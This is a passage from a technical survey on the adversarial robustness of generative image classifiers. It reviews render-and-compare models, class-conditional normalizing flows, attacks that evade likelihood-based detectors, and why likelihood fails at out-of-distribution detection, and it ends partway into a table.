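Yao, Regan and colleagues (2019), in *Image Decomposition and Classification Through a Generative Model*, avoided the separate search for each class. Their conditional VAE has one small decoder D_i per component, such as a digit or part of a traffic sign, and adds up the outputs. To classify an image, it adjusts the codes z and the component labels y at the same time, minimizing

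‖s(Σ_i y_i D_i(z_i)) − s(x)‖² + c Σ_i y_i

where s is a sigmoid function that sharpens contrast. The labels may take any value from 0 to 1 during the search, and the second term removes components that do little to improve the match. The program then rounds the clear cases and tries all combinations of the unclear ones.

The decomposition helps the model recognize new combinations. After training on "left turn", "right turn" and "no right turn" signs, the model recognized 95% of "no left turn" signs, while an ordinary network labeled 99% of them "left turn". But letting several decoders contribute to one image gives the model more ways to explain a digit wrongly. The model's clean accuracy on MNIST was 95%, compared with 99% for ABS.

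Yao and colleagues provide limited evidence of robustness to attacks. They used a single-step gradient attack and left PGD, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for later work. On MNIST, accuracy was 87% at a perturbation limit of 0.1 but 91% at 0.2. A competent attack would be at least as effective at the higher limit, since every smaller change is still allowed. On NORB, which contains photographs of toys in five categories, accuracy fell from 87.1% on clean images to 24.6% at 0.3 and 18.8% at 0.4, about what guessing would achieve. An ordinary network labeled a set of evolved abstract patterns as digits with high confidence, but their model rejected 90.6% of these patterns because it could not reconstruct them.

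### Rendering features instead of pixels

A classifier can avoid drawing every stripe if it reconstructs the internal features of a neural network instead of the image itself. RCNet, which Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robust 3D-aware Object Classification via Discriminative Render-and-Compare*, does this with a three-dimensional model of each object category. The model is a simple box with about 1,100 points on its surface, and each point stores a feature vector. Classification takes four steps:

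1. A convolutional network, ResNet50, turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors, with one position for every 8-by-8 block of pixels.
2. For each category, the program renders the box's features from 144 viewpoints and keeps the one that matches the grid best.
3. Gradient descent refines this viewpoint.
4. The category with the smallest remaining mismatch gives the label.

With f_i for the image's feature vector at position i, the mismatch is

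½ Σ (object) ‖f_i − C_r‖² + ½ Σ ‖f_i − b‖² + constant

The first sum runs over the positions that the rendered box covers, and C_r is the stored feature of the point rendered at each position. The second runs over the rest of the image, which the model compares with a single background feature b. The viewpoint corresponds to the code in ABS, but changing it only rotates the object, so the generator is much less able to imitate other categories.

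This restriction alone did not produce a good classifier. RCNet builds on NeMo, which estimates the pose of an object whose category is already known and trains a separate feature network for each category. When Jesslen and colleagues used NeMo's mismatches to choose a category, it labeled only 88.0% of ordinary photographs correctly. RCNet reached 99.1% after they gave all categories one shared network and trained that network to push the categories' average features apart. Much of RCNet's accuracy therefore comes from discriminative training.

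### Tests on occlusion, weather and unusual objects

Jesslen and colleagues tested RCNet on photographs of 12 kinds of objects, such as cars, chairs and airplanes, and pasted other objects over them to partly hide them. They also used OOD-CV, a benchmark of photographs that differ from the training images in pose, shape, texture, context or weather. *NOVUM* (Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a revised version of the paper with a new model, repeats these tests and adds 12 artificial corruptions, including blur, fog and JPEG compression.

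| Model | Nothing hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden | OOD-CV average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 99.3% | 93.8% | 77.8% | 45.2% | 57.2% |
| NeMo | 88.0% | 72.5% | 49.3% | 22.3% | 46.3% |
| RCNet | 99.1% | 96.1% | 86.8% | 59.1% | 86.0% |
| NOVUM | 99.5% | 97.2% | 88.3% | 59.2% | 85.2% |

The gains over ResNet50 are large, but the OOD-CV comparison is somewhat unstable because the ResNet50 average is 57.2% in the first version of the paper and 51.4% in the second. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, extended the benchmark to 17,649 test images, some found with searches such as "motorbike+batman". They chose each photograph to differ from the training data in only one respect. RCNet was roughly two to four times as accurate as ResNet50 on these shifts when a model had to get both category and pose right. Several of RCNet's designers also worked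 on the benchmark, so this is not independent confirmation.

NOVUM raises doubts about whether the rendering was responsible for the gains. It uses rendering to estimate the pose but not to choose the label. Instead, it scores category y by

S_y = Σ_i max( best match of f_i to any feature of y, best match of f_i to any background feature )

without checking whether the matched parts fit together in space. The matching takes about 0.01 seconds on one graphics card, while RCNet needs 0.8 seconds on eight older ones. Yet NOVUM handles occlusion slightly better and OOD-CV about equally well. When Jesslen and colleagues replaced the many local features with one feature vector per category, accuracy on half-hidden objects fell from 88.3% to 80.4%, and on mostly hidden ones from 59.2% to 44.0%. Having many separate parts to match evidently matters more at test time than synthesizing the whole object.

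The formula also explains the resistance to occlusion. A tree in front of a car resembles the stored background features more than the features of any category, so it adds the same amount to every score.

### What a deliberate attack could change

None of these results for RCNet and NOVUM involves a deliberate attack, so they don't establish adversarial robustness.

RCNet receives the photograph only as ResNet50 features, which exposes it to the kind of feature adversary that defeated deep Bayes on CIFAR-10. Training the features to separate categories on clean photographs does not limit how far a small change in the pixels can move them. The protection against occlusion would not help much either, because a pasted object mainly disturbs the features near it, while an L-infinity attacker can change every pixel and so disturb the features everywhere.

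A faster version of RCNet adds another weak point. It first runs an ordinary network and accepts that network's label without any rendering if the confidence exceeds 0.95. Otherwise, it uses the rendered features to check the network's three most likely categories, and searches all categories only if the match is still poor. On unoccluded photographs, this takes 12% of the computation of a full search. But an attacked image that the ordinary network misclassified with confidence above 0.95 would skip the comparison.

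Pixel reconstruction forces an attacker to change the image itself until a wrong class reconstructs it better than the correct one, but it also makes the generator use capacity on details irrelevant to the label. Feature reconstruction discards those details and works on large photographs, but it is only as reliable as the network that supplies the features. Of the two feature-based models, NOVUM would be easier to test because it computes a label in one pass, without searching over poses, so standard PGD could use its gradients directly.

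## Class-conditional flow models on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Schott and colleagues had suggested using normalizing flows to extend ABS beyond MNIST. A flow computes an image's exact likelihood in a single pass, without the search that makes ABS slow or the random codes that made deep Bayes erratic, and attackers can use its gradients directly. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained flows as classifiers, added a detector for improbable images, and attacked the classifier and detector together. On CIFAR-10, one of their attacks fooled the classifier and evaded the detector on every image.

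### From an invertible network to a label

A flow is a network f that turns an image x into a code z of the same size, with exactly one image for every code. The codes follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the likelihood of an image:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume around the image. If x is a single number and f triples distances near it, inputs in an interval of width 0.1 map to codes in an interval of width 0.3. The inputs are therefore three times as dense as their codes, and the second term of the formula corrects for this difference.

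Computing the Jacobian determinant of an arbitrary network with thousands of inputs takes too long. Glow, the 2018 flow on which Fetaya and colleagues based their models, therefore uses layers that split their input into two parts, a and b. Each layer leaves a unchanged and replaces b with s(a) · b + t(a), where a small network computes s and t. Because a is unchanged, subtracting t(a) and dividing by s(a) recovers b. The log-determinant is the sum of the entries of log |s(a)|.

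To turn a flow into a classifier, researchers give each class its own Gaussian in the space of codes. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows*, write the likelihood for class y as

log p(x|y) = log N(f(x); μ_y, Σ_y) + log |det J(x)|

where N is the Gaussian density with mean μ_y and covariance Σ_y. The determinant is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. With equally common classes,

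p(y|x) = N(f(x); μ_y, Σ_y) / Σ_c N(f(x); μ_c, Σ_c)

If all the covariances are the identity matrix, the classifier picks the class whose mean is closest to f(x). Izmailov and colleagues' version, FlowGMM, correctly labeled 99.63% of MNIST images and 88.44% of CIFAR-10 images.

The cancellation weakens the case for robustness. With identity covariances, the log-odds between two classes are linear in f(x), just as they were linear in the pixels of the two-pixel example. An ordinary network also ends in a linear layer, so a flow classifier differs in its training and in that f discards no information about the image. Keeping all the information is not enough to make a classifier robust. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*, trained a fully invertible network only to predict labels. It reached 90.00% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images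 and 7.71% under PGD at 8/255.

Training on likelihood gives a better reason to hope for robustness. FlowGMM should place few codes halfway between two class means, so its decision boundary should run through regions with few real images. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values and randomly placed means, two means lie about 78 standard deviations apart, and a typical code is about 39 standard deviations from the boundary. But an attacker's limit applies to pixels, and f can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in the code. In the network that Bai and colleagues attacked, PGD moved the images by an average of 1.5 in L2 and their codes by 24. Izmailov and colleagues found that codes halfway between two classes decode to poor images, which is consistent with a low-density boundary, but they showed this only for MNIST.

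### Three ways to train the classifier

Fetaya and colleagues compared three versions of their flow. The base version has one Gaussian per class and no separate classification loss. The reweighted version has the same Gaussians but minimizes

−log p(x|y) / D − log p(y|x)

where D is the number of pixel values. Dividing by D keeps the likelihood term from drowning out the classification term. The split-prior version reserves a small part of the code for the label and gives this part a different mean for each class. The rest of the code follows a Gaussian that depends on both the label and the reserved part. This lets the trainer put extra weight on classification without forcing the whole code to separate the classes.

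The table shows accuracy and bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values. Models that fit the data better have lower bits per dimension, and an uncompressed image uses 8 bits per value.

| Version | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
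| Reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split prior | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

The base version fits photographs best but classifies them worst, at about the level of ABS. The other two are about 27 points more accurate but fit slightly worse. Other models trained on mixed objectives show the same trade-off. Fetaya and colleagues saw it in PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. When they gave classification more weight, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 25.48% to 85.78%, while its fit worsened from 3.05 to 3.34 bits per dimension. They also tried replacing the Gaussians with heavier-tailed distributions, using a form of label smoothing, and adding a GAN loss, with little or no benefit.

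### Attacks on the classifier and its detector

The detector rejects any image whose bits per dimension exceed a threshold. Fetaya and colleagues set the threshold at 1.4 for MNIST, which accepts every clean test image, and at 4.0 for CIFAR-10, which accepts only 78.6% of clean test images.

They attacked the reweighted and split-prior versions with the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack and the label-only boundary attack. An attack counted as successful if it stayed within an L2 distance of 1.5 on MNIST or 33/255 (about 0.13) on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over the image, the CIFAR-10 limit would change each pixel value by only about 0.6 on the 0–255 brightness scale.

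Both attacks at first ignored the detector. Fetaya and colleagues then modified them to evade it. To the Carlini–Wagner loss they added the term

max( 0, −log p(x′) − T )

where x′ is the attacked image and T the threshold. This penalty disappears as soon as the detector accepts the image. For the boundary attack, they treated "non-image" as an extra class, gave that label to everything the detector rejects, and aimed for a particular real class. The usual starting point, random noise, no longer works because the detector rejects it. The modified attack therefore starts from a real image of the target class and moves toward the image under attack.

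In the table, the main number is the share of images on which the attack fools the classifier and passes the detector. The number in parentheses is the share on which the attack fools the classifier, whether or not the detector catches it.

| Dataset and attack | Reweighted, plain attack | Split prior, plain attack | Reweighted, modified attack | Split prior, modified attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
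| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0% (100%) | 1% (100%) | 17% (100%) | 14% (100%) |
| MNIST, boundary | 43% (82%) | 36% (80%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0% (97%) | 0% (0%) | 6% (99%) | 3% (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, boundary | 67% (100%) | 72% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

On CIFAR-10, the modified boundary attack succeeds on every image. Even the plain version passes the detector on 67% and 72% of images, not far below the 78.6% of clean photographs that pass, so the detector barely distinguishes attacked images from clean ones. The modified Carlini–Wagner attack gets through on at most 6%. A gradient attack that does so much worse than a label-only attack is a poor test of the defense. It combined misclassification and detection in one objective, an approach that also failed against deep Bayes. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma never ran the boundary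 attack on deep Bayes. (The 0% in parentheses is odd, because the harder version of the same attack fools that model on every image. The plain attack may have stalled.)

On MNIST, the modified boundary attack fails on every image, but the results of the other attacks contradict Fetaya and colleagues' description of their models as robust. Without the detector, the Carlini–Wagner attack fools both models on every digit. With the detector, the plain boundary attack still succeeds on 43% and 36% of images, so the combined systems withstand attack on at most 57% and 64%. ABS, which has no detector, kept 80% accuracy at the same limit under the attacks that Schott and colleagues tried.

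The modified attack probably misses these errors because it may never enter a region that the detector rejects, while the plain attack can cross such a region and end in one it accepts. Starting the modified attack from the plain attack's undetected successes would bring its success rate to at least 43% and 36%.

### Blending images from two classes

To find out why the modified boundary attack gave opposite results on the two datasets, Fetaya and colleagues looked at the images along its route. They took pairs of images from different classes, x₀ and x₁, and blended them:

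x_α = α x₁ + (1 − α) x₀, with α from 0 to 1

Both originals had to be correctly labeled and accepted by the detector. At α = 0.5, the result looks like a double exposure, and a good model of the classes should assign it low probability.

On MNIST, the likelihood falls as α moves away from either end, and the model's confidence in both labels drops. With 100 values of α tested for each of 1,487 pairs, the detector accepted every blend in only 0.5% of the pairs. On CIFAR-10, it accepted every blend in all 1,179 pairs. The blends had a slightly higher likelihood on average than the real photographs, and the predicted label changed smoothly from one class to the other. An attacker can therefore gradually change a photograph of a frog into one of a truck without triggering the detector.

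Lower contrast may explain part of this. An equal blend of two unrelated images with the same contrast has about 71% of that contrast, and Glow's likelihoods depend heavily on contrast. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) shows that, under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, doubling the contrast of SVHN's photographs of house numbers makes their likelihoods coincide with those of CIFAR-10. Fetaya and colleagues give a different explanation, that the label reveals little about a photograph's pixels, and they tested it by putting photographic backgrounds behind MNIST digits.

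### A nearly perfect model that an attacker can fool

A better model of photographs may not solve the problem, because Fetaya and colleagues proved that a close fit to the data is not enough in general. Gilmer and colleagues had already used concentric spheres to show that attacks can stay on the data manifold, but a generative classifier might still have detected such attacks by their low likelihood under every class. The construction by Fetaya and colleagues rules this out as well.

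The data are points in d dimensions, divided equally between two classes. Most points of class 0 lie in a thin shell (an annulus) with radii from 1 to 1 + Δ, and a small share λ₁ lie in the ball of radius 1 inside it. Most points of class 1 lie in an outer shell with radii from 2 to 3, and an even smaller share λ₂ lie in the same inner ball. The points are distributed uniformly within each region.

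The model matches class 1 exactly. It simplifies class 0 by treating its points as uniform over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ. This is almost true in high dimensions, where nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. The inner ball has only 1/(1 + Δ)^d of the larger ball's volume, so the model puts almost no class 0 points there.

Take d = 200, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 0.0005 and λ₂ = 0.000005. Since 1.1²⁰⁰ is about 190 million, the model expects about one class 0 point in 190 million to fall in the inner ball, when the true figure is one in 2,000. This changes the probabilities of the labels for a point in the inner ball:

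- True probability of class 0: λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂) = 0.99
- Model's probability of class 0: 1 / (1 + λ₂ × 1.1²⁰⁰) = 0.001

The model is confidently wrong there, but its overall fit is still nearly perfect by the usual measures. It mislabels only about one data point in 4,000. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.003 nats from the data distribution to the model and about 0.0003 nats in the other direction.

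The attacker picks a class 0 point in the thin shell, which the model labels correctly, and moves it just far enough inward to enter the inner ball, a distance of at most about 0.1. For comparison, two random points in the shell are typically about 1.5 apart. The true label is still almost certainly 0, but the model now gives class 1 a probability of 99.9%. The model also assigns the point a density about 950 times higher than before, so a detector for improbable inputs accepts it. Almost half of all data points lie in the thin shell and are open to this attack, while class 1 points in the distant shell are too far away for it to work.

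Higher dimensions make the attack easier. At CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the same λ₁ and λ₂ give the same probabilities with a shell only 0.006 thick. In general, for any required closeness of fit, perturbation size and level of confidence in the wrong label, there is a dimension in which such an example exists. The formal proposition guarantees success on more than a third of the data, while the figure in the main text is about one half, which is in line with the example here.

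The theorem shows that a small divergence between model and data, in either direction, does not guarantee robustness or the ability to detect attacks. It does not show that real models must fail. The vulnerable model is designed by hand to make its mistake exactly where it creates this weakness, and a model that represented the inner ball correctly would fit the same data without it. The theorem also does not show that photographs have this geometry, and Fetaya and colleagues leave open whether such vulnerability comes from the model or the data. But the example does show that training could easily miss the problem. Among 50,000 random data points, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, only about a dozen would be class 0 points in the inner ball.

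Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question density thresholds even when the model is perfect. Their argument concerns reparametrization, which means describing the same data in different coordinates. Rescaling pixel brightness in a nonlinear but reversible way loses no information, yet it multiplies each image's density by a factor that depends on the image. An image with lower density than another can end up with higher density, so whether a detector flags an image depends partly on the choice of coordinates. The classifier avoids this problem because the factor for a given image is the same for every class and cancels in Bayes' rule.

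### Attacks on the likelihood itself

An attacker can also target the likelihood instead of the label. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, used PGD to make real images look improbable to Glow and to RealNVP, an earlier flow. They capped how much each pixel value could change, measured in brightness levels out of 255. The table gives average bits per dimension for Glow on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained version used only attacked images during training, and the mixed version used equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

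| Training | No attack | Up to 1 level | Up to 2 levels | Up to 4 levels | Up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
| Adversarial | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Mixed | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

A change of one brightness level takes the average image well past a threshold of 4.0, like the one Fetaya and colleagues used, so an attacker could easily make a system reject genuine photographs. RealNVP was also vulnerable. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, 50 steps of the attack with a limit of 8 levels raised its score from 2.9 to 24.9, while random noise of the same size raised it only to 5.8.

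Pope and colleagues explain this sensitivity with a linear flow, whose images follow a single Gaussian. At the mean, a change of a given size lowers the likelihood most along the direction in which the data vary least. If the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a step of 0.1 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.005 in the first direction and 50 in the second. Adversarial training widens the Gaussian, which makes the drop smaller but also lowers the likelihood of clean images. In the experiments with Glow, training on both clean and adversarial images avoided most of this decrease.

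Numerical instability may contribute to the most extreme scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) used PGD to find images that Glow models with the scaling layers described above could not recover from their codes, although flows are invertible in theory. The changes to the images were no larger than the noise routinely added to training images. Residual Flows, which use a different kind of invertible layer, remained stable.

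The attack also works in the opposite direction. Pope and colleagues started with images of random noise and changed them by up to 8 levels until Glow assigned them about the same likelihood as real photographs. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, trained Glow on CelebA and could give a non-face image the same likelihood as any real face. They suggest that the training images are too few to fill such a large space, which leaves many "holes" among the codes where there is no training data but the model still assigns a high probability.

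These results are consistent with the CIFAR-10 blends. A flow's likelihood falls extremely fast in some directions and hardly at all in others, including those that lead from one class to another. The off-manifold conjecture, that adversarial examples have low likelihood, may hold for attacks designed without regard to likelihood. But an attacker who monitors the likelihood can avoid the directions in which it falls fast.

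Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021) report in *InFlow* that a flow with an added attention mechanism reliably detects outliers, including adversarial attacks. The important test is whether it still detects attacks that also target the attention mechanism. On MNIST, the detector of Fetaya and colleagues caught nearly all plain Carlini–Wagner attacks but often missed the plain boundary attack.

### Newer and larger flows

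Flows have improved since these experiments. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) introduced TarFlow, which replaces Glow's layers with transformers. It beat earlier likelihood results by a wide margin, and *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) still treats TarFlow as the leading design.

A better fit has not made TarFlow a strong classifier on its own. *Flowing Backwards* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with images reduced to 64-by-64 pixels. The method gives the model an equal mixture of all the class labels and predicts the label whose increased share would raise the likelihood fastest. This avoids computing a separate likelihood for each class. Accuracy was 39.97%, rising to 57.02% when training also matched the flow's internal features to those of a pretrained image-recognition network. For a version that works on compressed 256-by-256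 images, longer training improved the quality of the generated images but lowered accuracy from 45.97% to 40.22%. The study did not include adversarial attacks.

*Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also trained a separate TarFlow for each class and applied Bayes' rule, but used the flows to generate artificial images whose correct label probabilities are known. The best possible accuracy on these images, as opposed to real photographs, was 99.77% for three groups of animals and about 96% for ImageNet at 64-by-64 pixels. Researchers could test whether the weakness in the ball-and-shell example arises in practice by training a second generative classifier on the artificial images, attacking it, and using the original flows to check whether the correct label had changed.

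Other recent work uses flows to clean images instead of classifying them. *FlowPure* (2025) trains a continuous flow to turn attacked images back into clean ones, which then go to an ordinary classifier. PixelDefend used the same cleaning strategy.

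## Why the class label hardly changes the likelihood of a photograph

On CIFAR-10, Fetaya and colleagues found that their flow models gave images made by superimposing two photographs about the same likelihood as real photographs. They attribute this to the class label revealing very little about a photograph's pixels. Measuring that information in bits shows how little there is and why a likelihood detector doesn't flag a wrong label, but it explains less about adversarial examples.

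### An image term and a label term

A class-conditional generative model learns by lowering the average of −log p(x, y) over the training data. This loss has two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

With base-2 logarithms, the first part is the number of bits needed to encode the image, and the second is the number needed to encode the label once the image is known. A model that ignores the label and gives all C classes equal probability needs log C bits for the second part, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes.

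A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so at 3.5 bits per dimension it takes about 10,750 bits. Ignoring the label adds about 3.3 bits, an increase of 0.03%, or 0.001 bits per dimension. Researchers usually report bits per dimension to two decimal places, so a model that had learned nothing about the classes could have the same published score as one that always had the correct label. By comparison, the reweighted flow fitted CIFAR-10 worse than the base flow by 0.07 bits per dimension. That is about 215 bits per image, 65 times as many as ignoring the label adds.

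A model that is confidently wrong about the label gets a larger penalty than one that ignores it. If a model gives the true label a probability of 1 in 100,000, the penalty is 16.6 bits, and there is no upper limit. Fetaya and colleagues think this may help explain why other researchers found that giving a generative model the labels didn't improve its likelihood, and sometimes made it slightly worse.

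Maximum likelihood also tends to be "mode-covering". It heavily penalizes a model that gives real images almost no probability, but hardly penalizes one that also gives probability to images that never occur. Suppose a model puts 99.9% of its probability on meaningless images and distributes the other 0.1% exactly as real photographs are distributed. Every photograph then gets a thousandth of its ideal probability, which raises its negative log-likelihood by 10 bits, or 0.003 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image. Similarly, if a model of frogs spreads its probability evenly over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the negative log-likelihood of each frog image rises by only 3.3 bits.

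### Why a wrong label does not look unusual

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had hoped that if an attacker made a classifier call a cat a dog, a good generative model would give the image a much lower log p(x, "dog") than it gives images of real dogs. Their logit detector depends on this difference.

However, a classifier can be nearly certain of a label without a large difference in likelihood. Fetaya and colleagues calculate that the right class has a probability of at least 1 − δ if its log-likelihood exceeds that of every other class by

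log C + log( (1 − δ) / δ )

With ten classes and δ = 0.00001, this is 13.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 20 bits. The paper gives the figure as "about 6", which is its value in base-10 logarithms.

Photographs differ from each other by much more than 20 bits. The detector with a threshold of 4.0 bits per dimension rejected 21.4% of clean test images, while the average image scored about 3.5. So more than a fifth of the test images need at least 1,400 bits more than the average, and another 20 bits for a wrong label would not stand out. Fetaya and colleagues compared the likelihoods of test images under the correct class and under the most probable wrong one, and found the same thing.

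An image's likelihood could in principle differ much more between the right class and a wrong one, because the log C limit applies only to what a model loses on average by ignoring the label. An ideal frog model might give a picture of a truck a likelihood thousands of bits lower than the truck model does. But such a large gap would barely reduce the training loss, because the label term is already down to 0.00001 nats once the right label has a probability of 99.999%.

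### Digits on photographic backgrounds

On MNIST, the same kind of flow did give blended images a low likelihood. Fetaya and colleagues argue that the digit nearly determines most of the pixels, so that the average of a digit's training images predicts a new image of it well. In a photograph, the label "cat" does not determine where the cat is or how it is posed.

An MNIST label, like a CIFAR-10 label, carries at most 3.3 bits. The reweighted flow uses about 1,100 bits to encode a digit, so the label accounts for 0.3% of the total. That is ten times its share on CIFAR-10 but still very little, so what the remaining bits describe probably matters more. On MNIST, the black background takes almost no bits, so most of them describe the pen strokes, which also determine the digit, whereas most of the bits in a photograph describe details that have little to do with the class.

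To test their explanation, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with random CIFAR-10 photographs, converted to grayscale and shrunk. The label still depended on the same digit pixels, but the images became much harder to model. Blurring the backgrounds made modeling less difficult. The flows for these images used the reweighted loss.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
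|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on heavily blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on unblurred photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With unblurred backgrounds, the flow still classified 98% of the digits correctly. But its likelihood no longer distinguished blends of two different digits from the original images, a failure Fetaya and colleagues had also seen on CIFAR-10. A generative classifier can therefore be accurate and still fail to detect images unlike any in its training data.

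As with the CIFAR-10 blends, lower contrast may explain part of this result. Blending two digits over the same photograph would rule that out. Fetaya and colleagues report no adversarial attacks on these models, so the experiment is evidence only about detection.

### What the likelihood responds to

Likelihood detectors can fail even on images from a different dataset. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the SVHN images 2.389. Glow used about 3,300 fewer bits per image on a dataset it hadn't been trained on, a difference roughly a thousand times the most a class label can contribute. The same happened with a VAE and with PixelCNN, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. Images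 of a single uniform color had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues use pixel variance to explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. If a Gaussian model is fitted to data with standard deviation 1, new data with the same mean and standard deviation 0.5 gets a log-likelihood 0.375 nats higher per dimension on average, or about 1,150 nats higher over 3,072 independent dimensions. Graying the images, which lowers their variance, raised their likelihood, as this explanation predicts. The paper's formal analysis is only approximate and covers a restricted kind of flow, but *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) shows that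 even a simple multivariate Gaussian can reproduce the failure.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, look for the cause inside the network. A layer of Glow or RealNVP can raise the likelihood by stretching a pixel's value if it also shifts that value close to zero, which requires predicting the value well from the other pixels. Neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, so a layer can do this without information about the object. A flow trained on pictures of clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits just as well.

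They also show that flows can tell datasets apart. A flow trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of face photographs separated the two cleanly, but it still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. Narrowing the networks inside the layers, so that they could not just copy local detail, corrected the ranking of clothing and digits, so that clothing scored higher. In a flow trained on faces, the same change reduced the gap between house numbers and faces, but house numbers still scored slightly higher.

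Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a flow's architecture matters more here than the training objective, while Fetaya and colleagues suspect the objective. The two views are compatible, because maximum likelihood barely penalizes a model for covering extra images, and the architecture influences which extra images it covers. But they suggest different remedies, and a better architecture has not been enough so far. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that the denoising loss of a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator, can also fail badly as a detector. Among RealNVP models of different sizes, those that fitted faces better were not consistently better at rejecting CIFAR-10 images. Their explanation is that p(x) alone can't show whether an image is more likely to have come from another source, because that also depends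 on how probable the image is under that source.

### Likelihood ratios and typicality

One remedy is to subtract the part of the likelihood that has nothing to do with an image's content. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a second, "background" model on images in which they have replaced a random share of the pixels, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys the objects but leaves much of the general statistics. Their score is

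log p(x) − log p_background(x)

The measure of detection is the chance that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, the plain likelihood of a PixelCNN++ model gave 9.5% and the likelihood ratio gave 93%. For clothing against digits, the ratio raised the figure from 9% to 99%. One weakness of the method, as *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points out, is that it assumes both models describe the background equally well. That paper instead corrects the likelihood for the complexity of the image.

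A generative classifier compares two classes by their likelihood ratio, so the part of the log-likelihood that both classes share cancels. A flow can therefore classify well even though nearly all of its likelihood depends on things other than the class. The shared part does not cancel in a detector that uses the total likelihood.

Another remedy is to reject images with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. In a high-dimensional distribution, the point of highest density is very different from a typical sample. For a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the center, but almost all samples lie about 55 units away, where the log-density is some 1,500 nats lower. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore test whether the average log-likelihood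 of a batch of images is close to its usual value.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It did much worse on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes, flagging only about 20% of batches even when each had 150 images. When Glow was trained on faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images were so similar to those of faces that the test could not work.

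Neither remedy solves the problem of adversarial examples. An attacker needs only one image, so a test that works on batches gives little protection. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma suggested applying the same idea to single images by adding a lower limit on −log p(x, y) to their detectors, but left this for future work. Such a limit would catch uniform gray images but probably few of the CIFAR-10 blends, whose likelihood was only slightly above that of real photographs. The likelihood ratio might do better, but Ren and colleagues tested it on ordinary images from other datasets, not on images designed to pass it.

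Detection by likelihood remains an open problem. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) addresses it for flow models. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that existing corrections all reduce a model's information about an image to one or a few numbers.

### Early accuracies on CIFAR-10

The first generative classifiers that worked directly on pixels were often inaccurate on photographs, as we would expect if the label hardly changes the likelihood. The table gives their accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

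| Classifier | Trained on likelihood or its lower bound | With an added classification loss |
|---|---|---|
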